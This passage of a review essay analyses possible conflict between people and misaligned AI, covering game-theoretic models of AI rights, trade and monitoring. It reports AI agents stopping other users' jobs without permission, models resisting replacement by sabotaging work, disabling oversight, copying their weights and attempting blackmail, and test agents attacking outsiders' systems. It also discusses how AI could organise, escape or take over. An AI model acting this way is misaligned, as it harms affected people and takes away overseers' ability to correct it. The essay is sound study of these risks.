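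The answers also varied between runs. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same history of a dispute over an imaginary resource, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A government could not safely predict from a single test what its own AI adviser would recommend, let alone what a rival's would.

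Multiple-choice tests can also leave out answers that would prevent a conflict. Jensen and colleagues' arms-control questions offered only cooperation or refusal. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. They had no human answers to compare with the models' choices. The tests can show that a model is erratic or easily swayed by wording, but not how often its advice would lead a real government to war.

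### Separate agents and shared resources

Experiments on everyday tasks come closer to testing agents that serve different owners. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) introduces 77 scenarios in which several users need the same limited resource. It compares a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user has a separate agent.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results.

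In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, separate Opus agents found urgent appointments for patients in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. With stricter booking instructions, the separate agents did better than the single agent had, succeeding in 95.3% of cases. But those instructions required every agent to follow the same procedure, which rival owners might not accept.

The clearest parallel with the race to commit comes from group bookings and food orders. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and one user's agent placed the order. That agent had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with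 46% without the rule.

The agents in these experiments made mistakes and overrode one another, but they had no weapons and their users were not enemies. Requiring each agent to read its messages before committing would also help two delegates that are about to demand 60. The booking platform could impose this requirement on every agent that used it, but rival states would first have to agree on a platform and trust its operator.

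## War between people and misaligned AI, and legal rights as a remedy

Every agent in the experiments on shared budgets and bookings worked for a user, but a misaligned AI may have no owner who can stop it or sign a treaty on its behalf. Goldstein argues that such systems could go to war with people, defining war as any large, sustained and violent conflict that a party fights to achieve some goal. However, wars take organisation, and AI systems have no government to raise money or command forces.

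### Acting together without a state

Goldstein thinks AI systems could organise themselves in stages. They might begin with strikes against the companies that use their labour. Later they could pool money for shared goals such as research on AI capabilities, holding it in cryptocurrency and choosing projects by online poll. They could use a cyberattack to punish a system that broke the group's rules. A force that protected AI systems from hostile people might then grow until it could hold off a small state, and by then it could also collect taxes. A very large company run by AI systems might gain similar power without going through these stages.

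AI systems would not need a state to start fighting. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised AI systems could fight as guerrillas inside an existing country. Goldstein is especially concerned about countries with weak governments, which are more prone to civil war. If AI systems won a civil war there, they might gain a state of their own.

The early stages would probably give people some warning, since a strike by AI workers is easy to notice and owners can still switch weak systems off. A misaligned system might avoid giving that warning by copying itself. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that millions of copies with identical goals would in effect be a single actor if they could coordinate. But identical copies do not always coordinate well, as the shared-budget experiment showed, although the agents in that experiment were also serving different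 users.

### Why the war could be hard to limit

Enemies usually limit their wars in some way. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other in Korea but did not try to conquer each other's territory. Goldstein illustrates the choice between limited and total war with a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, so restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

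Enemies often have to settle on limits without discussing them, so they need an obvious place to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling called such places focal points. A coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can be a focal point. Limits hold better if each side can retaliate in kind when the other breaks them. An army that spares enemy civilians, for example, hopes that the enemy will spare civilians on its side.

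A war between people and AI systems would lack many of these limits. Any general-purpose AI system might join the fighting, so there may be no AI civilians whom people could spare in return for the safety of their own. AI systems may have no cities or borders, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, where an attack could kill many people. A ban on biological weapons would protect only people. There may be no AI prisoners, and neither side would have a record of which rules the other keeps.

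Goldstein may overstate the difficulty, because the two sides do not have to spare the same kinds of things. People could promise not to erase the stored copies of AI systems as long as no AI system attacked a city. But this would work only if the AI systems valued those copies and had no others hidden elsewhere, and people might be unable to check either condition.

### Goldstein's remedies

One of Goldstein's own suggestions is similar, and follows an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955. People could announce a list that paired each human city with a cluster of computers they would destroy if that city were destroyed. They could also keep military AI systems clearly separate from civilian ones, or give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war could stop at a border. Having physical bodies would give AI systems more reason to agree to limits on weapons.

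His other remedies aim to prevent war or make it harder for AI systems to organise. Governments could limit how fast AI capabilities grow and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. Developers could build systems with very different designs, which might make it harder for them to act together. Countries could give AI systems enough legal and political rights to make them identify with an existing state, or promise to intervene if AI systems rebelled in a weak state. Goldstein also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic government, because democracies almost never fight one another. That finding comes from countries whose voters could die or lose loved ones in a war, so it may not apply to AI voters that can be restored from a backup.

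Some of these proposals conflict. Giving AI systems a territory would mean that a war had borders, but it would also give them a base and perhaps a government, which the proposals against joint action try to prevent. Other proposals would shift power between the sides. AI systems would become weaker if they accepted an off switch and stronger if people let them improve themselves, so either deal would change what each side could demand next time. Fearon's result about small concessions offers some hope, since people could grant a permission in stages. But Goldstein points out that AI abilities sometimes improve in sudden jumps, so even a small permission could have a large effect.

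He also proposes more trade between people and AI systems, so that both would lose more from a war. AI systems would need some legal rights to trade in this way.

### The game without rights

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein start from current law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. If a system's goals overlap 40% with a company's, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The company gets the benefit, but everyone bears the risk that the old system will fight back to avoid deletion or retraining.

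In Salib and Goldstein's first game, people and an AI system can each attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the system down, retraining it or taking full control of it counts as an attack by people. A side that attacks has reason to make the other's defeat permanent, because a surviving enemy could strike back. The table lists the AI system's payoff first.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
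|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people leave the AI system alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Whatever people do, the AI system does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had kept the peace.

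The numbers are based on the assumptions that a winner gains resources, fighting destroys some of them, attacking is easier than defending, and war is most destructive when both sides attack. Threatening to punish the AI system would not help, because it already expects people to delete it.

### A right not to be deleted

One remedy is to ban people from deleting an AI system or changing its goals without its consent, but people could still make it work for them almost all the time. So in the second game, people choose between exploiting the system and leaving it alone, and the system chooses between attacking and obeying.

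| | People exploit AI | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The right changes only the bottom-left cell, where it moves 1,500 from people, who used to get 5,000, to the AI system, which used to get 0. An exploited system now does better by obeying (1,500) than by attacking (1,000), and people do better by exploiting an obedient system (3,500) than by leaving it alone (3,000). Neither side has a reason to change, so there is peace. Oddly, if people left the system alone, it would gain by attacking them.

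The remedy is also fragile. The right must move more than 1,000 from people to the AI system, or the system will attack. It must also leave people with more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting the system, which would tempt it to attack. Both are possible only if a one-sided attack was originally worth more than 4,000 to people.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that no such right can then produce a safe outcome. Such a right could still make war less likely in their game if the two sides act unpredictably. Suppose the right moves 1,100, which leaves people with 2,899. In the only equilibrium, people then exploit the AI system about 91% of the time, and it attacks about 9% of the time instead of always. This is a poor basis for policy because it requires both sides to know the payoffs exactly and to randomise in the right proportions.

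A larger problem is whether the AI system can trust people to keep honoring the right. Everything the right gives the system comes from people, so they gain by withdrawing the right. If they also expect the system to grow stronger, they have the motive for preventive attack discussed earlier. An AI system that foresees this has the same incentives as in the first game.

### Rights to trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which companies already have. An AI system could use these rights to trade with people, for example by providing a new vaccine in exchange for computing time to pursue its own goals.

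They use a small game to show why contracts matter. A buyer values some goods at 6, the seller values them at 1, and they agree on a price of 3. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3. Without courts, a party that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets 0, so neither risks trading and each gets 1. If the victim can sue, cheating leaves each party with 2, so both do better by keeping the agreement.

No court could enforce a contract not to go to war, because the winner might leave no court standing. Ordinary sales are small enough to enforce, and people and AI systems can repeat them. A war ends the trade. The larger game therefore looks like this:

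| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | 3 each per round |

After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein infer that each side can believe the other's promise to trade, because keeping it is in the other's interest.

That number understates how hard it is to keep the peace. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack brings the attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it happens, as if the attacker lost everything it had earned by trading. If it keeps those earnings, only the prospect of future trade can deter it, and both sides must always expect at least 1,667 more rounds. Peace would fail if both sides knew which round was the last, so Salib and Goldstein assume that trade has no fixed end.

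They also leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the parties are patient enough. Suppose each round counts for 0.1% less than the one before, either because the parties are impatient or because trade might end. Even an endless series of rounds is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per round. That is about 20% a year with one round a day, or less than 1% a year with one round a month. The parties could be less patient if each round brought larger gains than the last.

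Even when trade pays more, the game has a second equilibrium in which both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them help. Each side wants to trade if the other will trade and to attack if the other will attack. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will. If it is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds of trade, the side needs to be 50% sure, and at 10,000 only about 17%. Trade therefore has to be worth a good deal more than conquest before sides that doubt each other will choose it.

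Research on people offers some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This evidence may not apply to trade with AI systems, because none of the trading partners studied could copy themselves or double their abilities in a year.

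### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The dilemma requires a one-sided attack to be worth more than 3,000. An AI system that relied on people to run power stations and replace broken chips might gain less than that from defeating them. If people also gained less by attacking than by leaving the system alone, peace would be an equilibrium without any new rights, provided each side trusted the other to keep it. Rights could then help by showing that people meant to cooperate.

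The game also assumes that an AI system prefers not to be replaced. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights, the numbers that make up a model, to an outside server. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) adds experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. In both cases the researchers designed situations that gave the models a reason to resist, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they would.

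AI agents have also misbehaved outside such staged scenarios. In security tests in 2026, they went beyond the systems they were supposed to attack and interfered with outsiders' systems. These incidents support one part of Salib and Goldstein's argument, that people with no say in how a company uses its AI can suffer when it misbehaves. They also show that an agent can do harm while carrying out an assigned task, without any long-term plan of its own.

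The incidents provide much less evidence about war. A test agent that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish its task may not be trying to keep what it takes or to stop people from ever switching it off. An incident would support Goldstein's fears more directly only if AI systems held on to resources against their owners' will or joined other systems to resist them. Even that might be a small crime rather than the beginning of a war.

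### Would people keep their promises?

In the model, people respect AI property because trade makes them richer. But a company that now owns everything its AI system produces would have to share it, while everyone would benefit from a lower risk of war. The company would therefore have good reason to lobby against the law.

Voters might also want to tax AI property heavily. Salib and Goldstein reply that many countries respect the contracts and property of foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote, because governments know that extreme taxes would drive away trade. As a counterexample, they cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent because it could seize their assets. The seizures enriched those who carried them out, but the country's trade suffered because foreigners grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants, who might disappear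 into prison while still in debt.

Salib and Goldstein want people to grant rights before AI systems become dangerous. An early grant would be a costly signal, because people would be giving up income they could have taken from systems too weak to resist. They also consider it low-risk, because people would probably unite to override the rights if AI systems did something frightening. These two arguments conflict, because the more easily people can withdraw the rights in an emergency, the less an AI system can rely on them, especially if a different AI system could cause the emergency.

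### What AI systems could buy

AI systems could buy computing time, energy, land and human labour. Trade in existing resources eventually ends, once they belong to whoever values them most. After that, Salib and Goldstein's case for legal rights depends on human labour.

They argue that people could still sell their labour to AI systems even if those systems did every job better. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she gains by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Likewise, an AI system that is short of chips and whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, so that it can use its chips to search for primes instead of controlling repair robots.

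This works only if people do not need the resource that the AI system is short of. People can live without computer chips but not without energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Even if the system is short of something people do not need, the lawyer's example shows that both sides can gain from a deal, but not that the wage is enough to live on. AI systems could also build robots to do people's jobs more cheaply, and a system that needed nothing from people would have no reason to trade with them.

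People would be in a stronger position if they also kept some leverage, meaning something they could withhold or harm they could inflict. Salib and Goldstein suggest an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems seized power. Losing those chips might hurt AI systems much more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. But such a device could activate by mistake, and an AI system planning an attack would try to disable it first.

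### What rights would cost in control

An AI system with money could buy weapons, political influence or research to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make a system too powerful to defeat when people would otherwise have had some chance. They still expect rights to reduce the overall risk. They argue that a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights would at worst delay the war.

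That conclusion depends heavily on the first game being correct. Suppose people would lose half of all wars against a system without rights and every war against one that had used its rights to grow rich. If war is certain without rights and has a 15% chance with them, rights cut the chance of defeat from 50% to 15%. But if the chance of war without rights is only 20%, rights raise the chance of defeat from 10% to 15%. Someone who doubts that misaligned AI systems would attack by default should therefore be more cautious about giving them property.

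Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement from AI systems. Privacy would let the systems develop new abilities in secret, and if they could copy themselves without limit, they might soon outnumber people. Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights they did grant. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight or buying weapons and political influence, and could require them to record how they use computing power. Courts would set penalties by how much a breach helped a system gain power, since the breach might not have harmed anyone yet. Fines could deter a system that has property to lose, whereas threats cannot deter one that expects to be deleted anyway. Fines would stop working once a system was strong enough to ignore the courts.

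Courts would also have to know which system to fine. A single job may involve many copies of one model working with other companies' agents, and some of these systems may disappear when the job is done. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since any others might waste the corporation's money or break the law in its name. Over time, each corporation should come to behave like a single agent with stable goals, so fines could influence its behavior.

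Human ownership means the law can always trace a person, but it may also make the corporation less useful for keeping the peace. If the owner can withdraw the money or close the corporation, a misaligned system that runs it has little more security than it has now.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

A developer could offer an AI system rewards without waiting for the law to change. It could promise to give the system computing time, donate money to a cause it chose, or keep its weights if the system worked honestly or revealed that it was misaligned. Such a disclosure could be very valuable because researchers could study the system and look for the same fault in others.

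Suppose a misaligned system thinks it has a 5% chance of escaping human control, which it values at 100, and expects nothing if it fails. Staying hidden is then worth 5. It will reveal itself for any payment worth more than 5 if it is sure the developer will pay, or more than 10 if it thinks the chance of that is only 50%. A weak system that expects its developer to replace it soon may put its chance of escape at 0.1%, and would then accept a payment worth a fiftieth as much.

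As with offers of peace, a system with a modest goal would take little to satisfy. But a system that values every unit of resources equally would value a 5% chance of controlling everything as much as a guaranteed 5% of everything, which no company can offer. Payments are therefore least likely to work on the systems that would be most dangerous if they escaped.

The system would also have trouble believing the offer. Its developer controls almost everything it reads, and researchers often test models with invented stories, such as the warnings that another system would replace them, so a genuine offer could look like another test. The developer could promise never to lie in messages marked in a particular way, and could give the money to an outside trustee before asking any questions. Even then, the system would need a way to check that the trustee existed.

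A system with no hidden goals could also make a false confession to collect the payment. The developer should therefore pay only for evidence it can check, such as the location of a flaw the system deliberately left in code. The developer would also have to keep rewarded confessions out of later training, or it might teach new systems to confess even when they had nothing to reveal.

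## Whether powerful AI systems would respect human property

Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AI systems legal rights ultimately depends on those systems wanting human labour. If machines eventually do all useful work, people will have no labour to sell and will live on what they own, as many retired people do now. Some writers think AI systems strong enough to take this property would still leave it alone. Others think people would keep it only if the systems cared about them.

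### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi takes the first view and compares people to Alaskans. Property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because Americans everywhere would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same worry if some of them robbed people. Property rights would therefore give them a reason to protect everyone's property, including that of people who produced nothing.

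Suppose people own 10% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the systems seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what each already has, each becomes about 11% richer. A system that values every unit of wealth equally would expect to lose overall if the seizure created a risk of more than 10% that it would later lose everything. If people own only 1%, a risk above 1% is enough to deter it. Owning little therefore gives people some protection, provided that seizing their property would still make other owners fear for their own.

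Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and eliminated private trade. Assadi says in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot explain the whole collapse. The seizures also hit the people whose work kept the economy going, and taking property from owners who no longer worked might do much less damage.

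Assadi also expects property rights to give companies a stronger incentive to align AI systems. A system that could keep its wages would repay its training costs only voluntarily, so companies would have to build systems that were willing to do so. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a company able to do this could probably align its systems in other ways, which would leave little need for property rights. Assadi replied that the first systems may be easy to align but later ones could drift away from human values, and people would then need property law to protect them. If companies were unwilling to rely on voluntary payments, the law could give them a fixed share of each system's earnings.

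### Shared law and modest needs

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing a law with robots than about sharing values with them. He reasoned that it matters little what robots want if they get it mainly by trading under rules that everyone accepts. He compared choosing robot successors to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they look for a country whose citizens respect property. Retirees are safest if citizens use the same law that protects them to keep the peace among themselves.

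Matthew Barnett's 2024 case for granting AI systems freedom offers a different reassurance. As Mohseni describes it, an AI system that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who want only a comfortable life would take few resources, so a system with a limited goal would gain little by taking what they have. This is less reassuring if the system's goal has no limit.

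### A superintelligence that holds back

Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would restrain a superintelligence that cared nothing for people. In his example, the system makes paperclips and wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the system buys the zinc. Thompson then assumes the system is too strong to punish and finds three other restraints.

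The first is competition. If several superintelligences rule different areas, people can move some of their production away from one that takes too much. Suppose taking everything is worth 10 to the local ruler now but only 2 in each later period, because people leave. Taking a moderate amount is worth 4 in every period. The ruler does better with moderation if it values a payoff in the next period at more than 75% of the same payoff now.

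A single ruler that nobody can escape has a similar incentive, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. With the same numbers, a patient ruler would tax people rather than take everything they have. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a settled autocrat may treat subjects better than a passing bandit does.

The third restraint is trade on credit, which could work even if the superintelligence had only one chance to take from people. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal, and offer to make more only if the system paid in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 5 to the system on delivery, and ignoring people and doing something else is worth 3. The system would pay in advance if it valued zinc delivered later at least 60% as much as zinc delivered now.

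Thompson concludes that the worst outcome would occur only if people could neither punish nor escape the superintelligence and it was also impatient. He expects it to be patient because backups could keep it running indefinitely. But he points out that the same reasoning could still lead a superintelligence to enslave people and keep them healthy and educated so that they produced more.

All three restraints depend on people producing something that the system could not get with fewer resources on its own. Thompson thinks they would, for the same reason that the lawyer in the earlier example pays an accountant. But if the system could put machines on the same land and get 6 per period from them, theft would be worth 10 now and 6 in each later period, and the system would steal no matter how patient it was. Patience could even make theft more likely, since a patient system would be more willing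 to spend years building the machines.

### When AI no longer needs people

Mohseni models how a bargain changes as this need declines. People and an AI system divide one unit of resources, and people receive a share x. Their welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources when people use them. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, s is 10 and they reach the same welfare with a share of 0.1.

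The AI system also benefits from human work, as long as people receive enough to keep doing it. With their help, its output equals its capability multiplied by its share of the resources. Its independence is the fraction of that output it could produce without them, ranging from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

Suppose the system's independence is 0.6 and it does not care about people at all. If it keeps everything and works alone, it gets 60% of its maximum output. If it gives people a share of 0.1 and they cooperate, it gets 90%, and it would gain from any deal that gave them less than 0.4. At an independence of 0.95, it would offer less than 0.05, which would leave people with a welfare below 0.39. Exchange alone can secure people a share of 0.1 only while independence is below 0.9, assuming that 0.1 is enough to keep them working. Capability does not change this limit, because a more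 capable system gains more from cooperation but could also do more alone, and these effects cancel out.

Even below that limit, people may not get 0.1. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if bargaining failed (its disagreement point), which can be worse than life before AI. Suppose people need a share of 0.02 to keep working, and a breakdown would halve their earlier welfare. A system with nearly all the bargaining power could offer them about 0.04. That would leave them half as well off as before AI, but refusing would leave them no better off. This could happen peacefully, even if the system depended completely on people. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. Exchange could have left both sides better off in 62% of the combinations, but did so in only 37%. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

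If AI systems competed for human partners, people would receive more, but never more than their help was worth. At an independence of 0.95, no AI system would offer more than 0.05, however many were bidding.

People could also have leverage because they could damage the system if bargaining failed. Mohseni measures this damage as a fraction of what the system would produce with all resources at full productivity. A fully independent system gains from giving people a share of 0.1 only if they could otherwise do damage greater than 0.1 of that output. If the system is only partly independent, the two kinds of leverage add up. At an independence of 0.95, people's help adds 0.05 of that output, so the damage they could do need only exceed 0.05 for the system to gain from giving them the same share.

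This kind of leverage weakens if the system's output grows faster than people's ability to do damage. If people can always destroy 20 units of output, they can destroy 20% of what a system produces when it makes 100 units, but only 2% when it makes 1,000. A system restrained only by threats would also be better off if people did not exist.

### How much alignment people would need

If the system is fully independent and people have no way to penalize it, they can stay as well off as before only if it gives weight to their welfare. In the model, alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the system gives to human welfare, and the remaining weight goes to its own goal.

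At a capability of 100, giving people a share of 0.1 leaves the system with 10 fewer units of output and raises human welfare from 0 to 0.63. A system with alignment α gains from this only if 0.63α is greater than 10(1 − α), so α must be at least 0.94. If the system also has all the bargaining power, the threshold rises to about 0.96, because the system will stop giving when the next unit of resources does more for its own goal than for people. At a capability of 1,000, both thresholds are above 0.99.

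Mohseni warns that any particular value of α depends on the units used to measure the two sides' payoffs. More generally, the required α approaches 1 as capability grows, but only if the system's goals are insatiable, which in the model means that extra resources become more and more valuable to the system relative to their value to people. If the system's total output were worth only 1 to it, however capable it became, the required α in this example would be about 0.14. Growth could also help people. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people would need a share of only 0.01, and the required α at a capability of 100 would be about 0.73, even if the AI side had all the bargaining power. Human productivity may not keep pace, however, since people will always need some land, food and energy.

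Training could also make a system care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as a measured score. If its alignment is 0.95 but the score reflects only half of any change in welfare, the system bargains like one with an alignment of about 0.90, which is too low in the main example.

People may want the ability to correct an AI system as well as a comfortable life. Satisfying them would then require a larger sacrifice from the system, because correction could stop it from pursuing its goal. Mohseni shows that some alignment is necessary in this case even if the system's goal is limited. The more effective human correction is, the more alignment the system needs to accept it. This is a good reply to Barnett's argument only if people will insist on keeping control after they have become rich.

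### Halting development

People could also stop AI development while they still had leverage. Mohseni examines this choice by adding a second period to the model. People can halt development and keep the present bargain, or let the system become more capable and independent and then bargain again. They halt if they expect to do worse in the second bargain.

Halting an AI system's growth can leave both people and the system worse off, since a more capable system could produce enough to benefit both. But the system would have little reason to keep a promise to share the gains. People are then in the same position as A in the earlier two-period example, except that they can halt their rival's growth without starting a war.

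Mohseni considers a case in which capability rises from 2 to 100, and varies how much independence and bargaining power the system gains. With no alignment, people halt in 65% of the combinations even though continuing could have left both sides better off. The figure rises to 86% when alignment is 0.8, because people get an excellent first bargain from such a system and so have more to lose by continuing. It falls to 43% at an alignment of 0.99, and from 0.998 upwards people never halt.

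The system could avoid a wasteful halt to its development by making a binding commitment to share resources with people later. But the commitment would have to bind a system that might eventually outthink whoever enforced it. The terms would also depend on who had leverage at the time of the agreement. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitments while people can still halt development.

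### Selection among AI systems

Even if the first powerful systems care about people, their successors may not. AI systems come in many variants, and developers copy some and retire others. If each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps, an aligned variant that leaves people a tenth of its resources will grow more slowly than a misaligned one that leaves them nothing.

Penalties can remove this advantage. If monitors confiscate half the resources of every misaligned variant they catch, they must catch at least 20% of them for the expected loss to be as large as the 10% that aligned variants give up. Developers also impose this kind of penalty when they retire a misaligned variant, as do customers when they stop using it.

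If the monitors are themselves AI systems, enforcement can weaken as misaligned variants become more common. Suppose monitors would catch 40% of misaligned variants if every monitor were aligned, and that this rate falls in proportion to the share of monitors that are misaligned. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below 50% of the population and take over if they start above it. If better evasion cuts the 40% to 25%, the threshold falls from 50% to 20%. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

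Selection is also a problem when every system cares about people to some extent. Each would prefer that another system support people, so the most caring systems give the most and grow the slowest. In this example, the human share eventually falls to 0.1 or below if even one system with resources is less aligned than a single system would need to be. A single well-aligned system therefore cannot protect people forever unless something restrains its competitors.

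These results depend on the assumption that keeping more resources makes a variant spread faster. As long as people decide which systems to copy, a generous system may spread because it is generous. Generosity would lose this advantage once AI systems controlled their own reproduction.

### Whether AI systems could exclude only people

Assadi replies to such arguments that an AI system which needs nothing from people still needs secure property. This reply fails if AI systems can exclude people without making one another's property less secure. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they could. One system might get so far ahead that it controlled the world and needed no agreement with anyone. Several systems might jointly build a successor to serve all their goals, or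 merge their minds to avoid wasteful competition.

Assadi accepts that a single dominant system would have no reason to respect property, but considers one unlikely. Assadi gives a 5–10% chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing many more chips. Assadi expected a gradual transition partly because AI abilities were so uneven, citing models from late 2025 that excelled at competitive programming but struggled to book a flight. Newer models have replaced them, so their weaknesses are now poor evidence about how gradual the transition will be.

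Assadi also doubts that separate AI systems would coordinate perfectly. Their neural networks are opaque, so sharing them would not prove that a promise was sincere. Two systems could jointly build a third to enforce an agreement, but one of them might hide a flaw in the third system.

In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that the systems might take property only from those who did nothing useful. Assadi replied that newer systems will eventually make every current one obsolete, so a system with savings would not want to lose its property when that happened. Even a system certain to stay useful might fear a strike. In one example, the best systems do 60% of all work and weaker ones do 40%. If the best systems robbed people, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the best systems could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on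 the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could threaten to wreck those computers first.

A seizure of human property would therefore give each AI system reason to worry about its successors if the systems inferred that obsolete owners lose their property, but not if they inferred only that humans do, because no AI system will ever turn into a human. AI systems could encourage the second inference by guaranteeing one another's property before taking any from humans. Assadi thinks a division between AI systems and humans is unlikely unless people push the systems into it by denying rights to all of them.

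Assadi's argument is also weaker for partial losses than for total ones. Governments that secure property well still tax it, and a special tax on idle human owners would alarm other owners less than seizure would. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them. When Filan asked about the risk of extinction or human slavery, Assadi gave a personal guess, not based on a model, of roughly 5–10% if AI systems have property rights and perhaps twice that if they do not.

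### Settlers, conquered peoples and horses

Conquerors have often left the conquered some property. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. Assadi tells a story in which the Mongols considered killing the population of northern China and turning its farms into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. But these conquerors wanted taxes or help with governing, so their restraint supports Thompson's argument about rulers who depend on their subjects' output more than it supports Assadi's about owners who produce nothing.

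The colonisation of Tasmania is the closest case Assadi finds to one in which seizing everything was rational. British settlers arrived in the early nineteenth century with an enormous technological advantage. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting and removed most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where they gradually died. Assadi emphasises that the two groups had never shared a property system and that the Tasmanians had no central authority for the settlers to negotiate with. People and AI systems could avoid such a sudden meeting if AI developed gradually within existing law.

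Sharing a legal order did not save the Cherokees, however. They had treaties with the United States, and many had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's government forced the Cherokees out. Assadi argues that this was irrational, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. But the removal does not seem to have made white Americans' property less secure from one another. Trust fell mostly among people who could expect the same treatment, which suggests that a powerful group can sometimes rob outsiders without frightening its own members.

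Mohseni gives the example of the United States, which lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Owners had fed the animals because they were useful, and when they no longer were, the country's growing wealth did not preserve their numbers. The comparison is imperfect because horses owned nothing and could not bargain. If they had owned shares in tractor companies, they could have paid for their own feed, as long as people recognised their ownership.

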